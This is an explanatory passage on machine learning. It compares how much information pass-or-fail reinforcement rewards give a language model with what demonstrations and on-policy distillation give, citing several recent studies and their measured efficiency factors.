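The measured ratios roughly follow the ratio of bits. The write-up counts every verdict as a full bit, which would predict a ratio of only 6.6 for N = 100. Partial credit slowed learning. When the reward depended on how close the guess was, the network took 7,004 rounds for N = 10 and didn't learn the number within 10,000 rounds for larger N. The author attributes this to the network collecting credit for near misses. In a version of the experiment with language models, training mostly failed.

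John Schulman made the argument for language models in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of fine-tuning with few parameters from the AI company Thinking Machines. A policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of ln p_w(y|x) by one number, the reward minus an average. The gradient depends only on the response, which the model wrote without knowing how the checker would judge it, so all the new information about what the checker rewards comes from that number. If the number can take B values, the update provides at most log₂ B bits of this information, or one bit for a pass-or-fail reward, however long the response is. A demonstration can provide information with every token.

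By this count, training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provides at most 320,000 bits. Schulman predicted from this estimate that very small changes to a model would be enough for this kind of training. In the company's experiments, changing about 3 million parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as changing all of them. He adds that one bit per response is an upper limit, though other learning algorithms might extract more, and that a model that never earns a reward gets zero bits.

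Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) counts information per token of text instead of per response. When a model learns to predict ordinary text, each token provides at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once training is well under way. A pass-or-fail verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token on a chain of reasoning longer than 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token on tasks that take a million tokens. The rate is low both because a verdict contains little information and because the model has to write a long response to get it. Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in ordinary text has little value. He suspects that the shortage mainly makes learning narrower, so that models improve on the tasks they train on and less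 on others.

### Surprise and averages

A label is at least as informative as a verdict, because anyone who knows the label can work out the verdict on any guess. Another common version of the argument wrongly implies that verdicts are more informative when the model is usually right. It plots the information in a label as log₂(1/p), where p is the model's probability for the correct answer, next to the average information in a verdict. The curves cross at p = 0.5, and the verdict curve is higher above that point.

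A fair comparison between a label and a pass-or-fail verdict uses the average surprise over all possible labels, not the surprise of one particular label, because the figure for the verdict is also an average. For example, a model might give one label a probability of 0.5 and divide the rest equally among 999 others. The surprise is 1 bit if the favourite is correct and almost 11 bits if another label is. The average is 5.98 bits, compared with 1 bit for the verdict on the favourite. The calculation for K = 1,000 avoids the problem because it treats all labels as equally likely, so the surprise of any one label equals the average.

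The advantage of demonstrations also depends on someone else having found the correct response. According to *sft v rl* (2025), a set of notes on these bounds, a correct response that the model would have written with probability α can provide log₂(1/α) bits, which is again 9.97 bits for α = 0.001. But if the learner has to find the response itself, by drawing about 1,000 responses and keeping the one that passes, it gets only about 0.01 bits per response drawn.

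### Which bits matter for the task

Counting bits gives the right order of magnitude when a learner has to find one label by trial and error, but it can be badly wrong when the learner needs something else. In single-label classification with 1,000 labels and an accuracy of 0.001, when no rule is perfect, partial feedback required about twice as much data as full information, not the 874 times as much estimated by counting bits. Most of the information in each label concerns the particular example, while the learner only needs to know how often each rule is right. The learner can also guess labels much better than uniformly at random.

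Demonstrations written in ordinary language contain even more information that the learner doesn't need. Two correct solutions to the same problem may differ in almost every word, so a model that learns to predict the exact wording of one learns many details that don't affect whether the answer is right. A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit, but that bit is about success at the task.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this difference by restricting how much a model could change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems, using either worked solutions or pass-or-fail verdicts on its answers. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the test problems.

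| Parameters trained | Accuracy after training on solutions | Accuracy after training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, so the whole change that raised accuracy from 76% to 91% fits into 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that an update this small can't store both the useful and the irrelevant parts of a demonstration, and that the model has no way to tell them apart. With pass-or-fail rewards, features that lead to correct answers are repeatedly rewarded, and irrelevant ones average out.

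These results concern how much a model has to store rather than how many examples it needs. Training on solutions worked best with at least a million trainable parameters, and it needed changes to the model 100 to 1,000 times as large to match the performance of training on verdicts. The model may also have seen similar problems before, in which case a few bits could be enough to bring out an ability it already had.

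Training on pass-or-fail rewards can also teach models what many more demonstrations do not. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to multiply together 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A quarter of the training sequences included a full calculation before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the calculation easily but couldn't learn to give the answer directly. Even after about ten million sequences, their most likely response was to guess without calculating, which was right half the time. After training on pass-or-fail rewards, they soon reached 100% accuracy.

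At first, the model writes out the calculation for 25% of prompts and gets all of these right. It guesses on the other 75% and gets half of them right. Responses with a calculation therefore make up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 40% of its correct responses. If the model trains only on its correct responses, this becomes its new share. Once the share exceeds one third, the most likely response includes the calculation, so in this idealized version one round is enough. Starting from 1%, it would take six rounds, because the odds of writing out the calculation double each time.

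These models had already learned how to calculate from the demonstrations, so they only had to learn from the pass-or-fail rewards which kind of response to prefer. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method works in a simplified setting as long as full calculations aren't exponentially rare in the data. This condition again requires a starting model with some chance of success.

### Measured comparisons with denser feedback

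On some tasks, demonstrations are clearly better. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing AI training failures, with a checker that gives partial credit. On the hard problems, the starting model scored 0.311. Training on 1,200 demonstrations raised this to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314.

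Fifteen steps is a short run, so this comparison doesn't show how many verdicts would replace the demonstrations. In a longer test, 60 steps of GRPO after the supervised training added 0.22 points on similar problems, which was within the margin of error, and 0.33 points on problems of a different kind. The gains were probably small because the fine-tuned model made the same mistakes in every attempt at a problem. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it learns nothing when they all earn the same reward.

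On-policy distillation provides a closer comparison, because the model still learns from its own responses. A stronger model, the teacher, scores each token the student writes by comparing the two models' probabilities for it. Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model on pass-or-fail verdicts for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same performance in fewer than ten steps. Distillation also used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it works with shorter responses and smaller batches.

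Other comparisons give similar factors. The developers of Qwen3 tried two ways of further training a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on pass-or-fail rewards took 17,920 hours of processor time and raised the score to 67.6%, while distillation took 1,800 hours and raised it to 74.4%. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko et al., 2026) reports 6.7 to 12 times greater sample efficiency for its distillation method than for recent reinforcement learning methods.

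These factors are far smaller than the number of tokens in a response, which can be in the thousands and is the factor a simple count of bits would suggest. They also leave out the training needed to produce the teacher. In the 70-step experiment, the teacher existed only because a model had already learned from pass-or-fail rewards.

For many tasks, nobody can supply a teacher or a demonstration. A program can check a proof that no one has written yet, or test code for a problem that no one has solved. Full information is then unavailable, as it is for the website that can't observe clicks on stories it didn't show. One model has to find the first correct responses by trial and error, but others can then learn from those responses or use that model as a teacher, without repeating the search.
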